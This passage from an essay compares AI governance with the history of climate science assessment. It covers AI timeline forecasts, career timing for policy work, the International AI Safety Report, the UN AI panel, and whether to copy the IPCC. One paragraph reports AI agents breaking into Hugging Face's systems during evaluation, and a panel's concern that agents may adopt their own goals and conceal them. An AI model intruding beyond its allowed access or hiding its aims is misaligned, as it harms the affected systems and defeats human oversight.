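Some people think the dates are much too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real-world performance also doubled every four months, this gap would mean a delay of only 20 or 21 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than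 the extrapolations between June and October, so the delay could be much longer and still growing.

Forecasters who expected slower AI progress have not been very accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give less weight to forecasts that advanced AI will arrive late, though 18 months is a short test of forecasts about the 2040s.

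If the most important decisions come in 2027 or 2028, someone starting a career now will be too late even if they move into policy as quickly as Hansen, who took seven years. If the decisions come around 2040, they could match Hansen's or Jaeger's timeline but not Sundararaman's, and matching Bolin's would take until 2056. Someone unsure when the decisions will come might reasonably train anyway, knowing they may well arrive too late.

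If advanced AI arrives soon, the better plan is probably to inform people who already have the standing to influence policy, as happened with Goodman at Villach. Advocates could teach legislative staff and senior officials, or write the short proposals that those officials will look for in a crisis. Longer training would be more useful if AI development slowed down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which might give people starting now years more to prepare.

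### How AI differs from climate

The physics that climate scientists learned remained valid for decades. Scientists at Villach in 1985 still used the warming range that Charney's panel gave in 1979, and researchers on Mauna Loa still measure carbon dioxide, as Keeling did. METR, by contrast, has had to add much longer tasks to the set it used for its original chart, presumably because the old ones were becoming too easy for AI models.

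Detailed knowledge of a particular AI model may be of little use in two years, while knowledge of how ministries or treaty talks work should last longer. This makes the third step of the argument more important for AI than it was for climate, but the climate case is a fairly weak test of it. In 1988 Bolin could draw on his contacts and organising experience, but his knowledge of the carbon cycle was also still good. Sundararaman and Watson are better tests, but they are only two people.

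Most climate evidence was also public. A sceptical senator could ask any university scientist about Keeling's measurements, and Hansen's critics could check his calculation. But much of the important evidence about AI belongs to companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot check those conclusions properly. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relied more on this assessment than on any other source.

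An independent scientist could become an authority on climate by reading journals and running a model. In AI, someone may also need a job at a company, or an agreement with one, to know what the newest systems can do. That job or agreement may then limit what they can say about those systems. Hansen faced a similar problem as a government employee, but the White House could only alter his testimony, not suppress his results, because he had already published them.

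AI is already a political issue. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. A student who takes up AI policy today is therefore more like someone who took up climate in 1989 than like Bolin in 1959.

Starting late has some advantages. Jobs in AI policy already exist, whereas Revelle had to persuade officials that CO2 was worth their time. People preparing for these jobs can also be fairly sure that governments will want advice. But there will be more candidates for each job, so each person is likely to make less difference. People who miss the first policy window for AI may get another. Congress took up climate after the food crisis of the 1970s, lost interest and returned to it in 1988. But fast AI progress could make the gaps between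 windows much shorter, or leave nothing important to decide by the time a later one opens.

### The international bodies that assess AI

Two international assessments of AI have roughly the job that the AGGG and the IPCC had for climate. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Its chairman is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the experts decide what goes into the report.

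Bengio resembles Goodman as well as Bolin. He had decades of standing as a scientist, but he began to speak prominently about the dangers of AI only in 2023, a few months before governments chose him to chair the report.

The newer body is the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up by a resolution of 26 August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Verner Suomi made almost the same point about climate in 1979.

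The UN Scientific Panel on AI followed with its first short brief on 21 September, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity failed. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

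| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1988 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Members | Governments | Experts | 40 experts |
| Governments' part in the text | Approve summaries line by line | Advise through nominees | None intended |
| Main reports | Every six to seven years | January 2025, February 2026 | Yearly, plus short briefs |

Not everyone accepts that the UN panel is neutral. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He thinks this makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, and notes that elsewhere in its report the panel blames most harm on design and deployment decisions. The IPCC has met similar criticism.

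### Should governments copy the IPCC?

The best reason to copy the IPCC is that governments paid attention to it, which they had not done with the AGGG. The UN's AI panel is closer to the AGGG in this respect. It has more members than the AGGG and a mandate from the General Assembly, but governments do not approve its reports.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with its climate panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the AI panel and more influence over who joined it. Rich countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. In 1986, by contrast, American officials wanted governments in charge of assessing the climate.

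Oweke also points out that the resolution creating the AI panel was vague about the panel's procedures because governments could not agree on more detail. The IPCC's plenary, a meeting of all its member governments, sets rules on matters such as conflicts of interest. Such rules may matter even more for AI. Governments wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Excluding them would deprive the panel of some of the people who know most about the newest systems.

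The strongest argument against copying the IPCC is that it is slow. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 18 to 21 times during one of the IPCC's six- or seven-year cycles. Even between yearly reports, they would grow eightfold. The IPCC also decides by consensus, so a few governments have been able to delay agreement on the dates of its next reports. Countries that want to win a race to build advanced AI would also have reason to delay a report they disliked.

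However, the IPCC was faster in its early years. Governments adopted its first report in August 1990, just over three years after WMO's council had asked for an assessment and less than two years after the panel's first session. The UN panel on AI produced its preliminary report only ten months after the resolution. Its short briefs are quicker still, but they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and a serious mistake in one could damage the reputation the panel is still building.

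Governments could have a stake in an AI panel, as they do in the IPCC, without approving its wording line by line. They could set some of the panel's questions, send officials to discuss drafts, and be required to respond to each report by a fixed date, while the experts kept control of the text. A large majority could settle disputes about procedure, as Agrawala once suggested for the IPCC's summaries. Governments would find it easier to reject a report whose wording they had not approved, but they would at least receive it while the systems it assessed were still in use.
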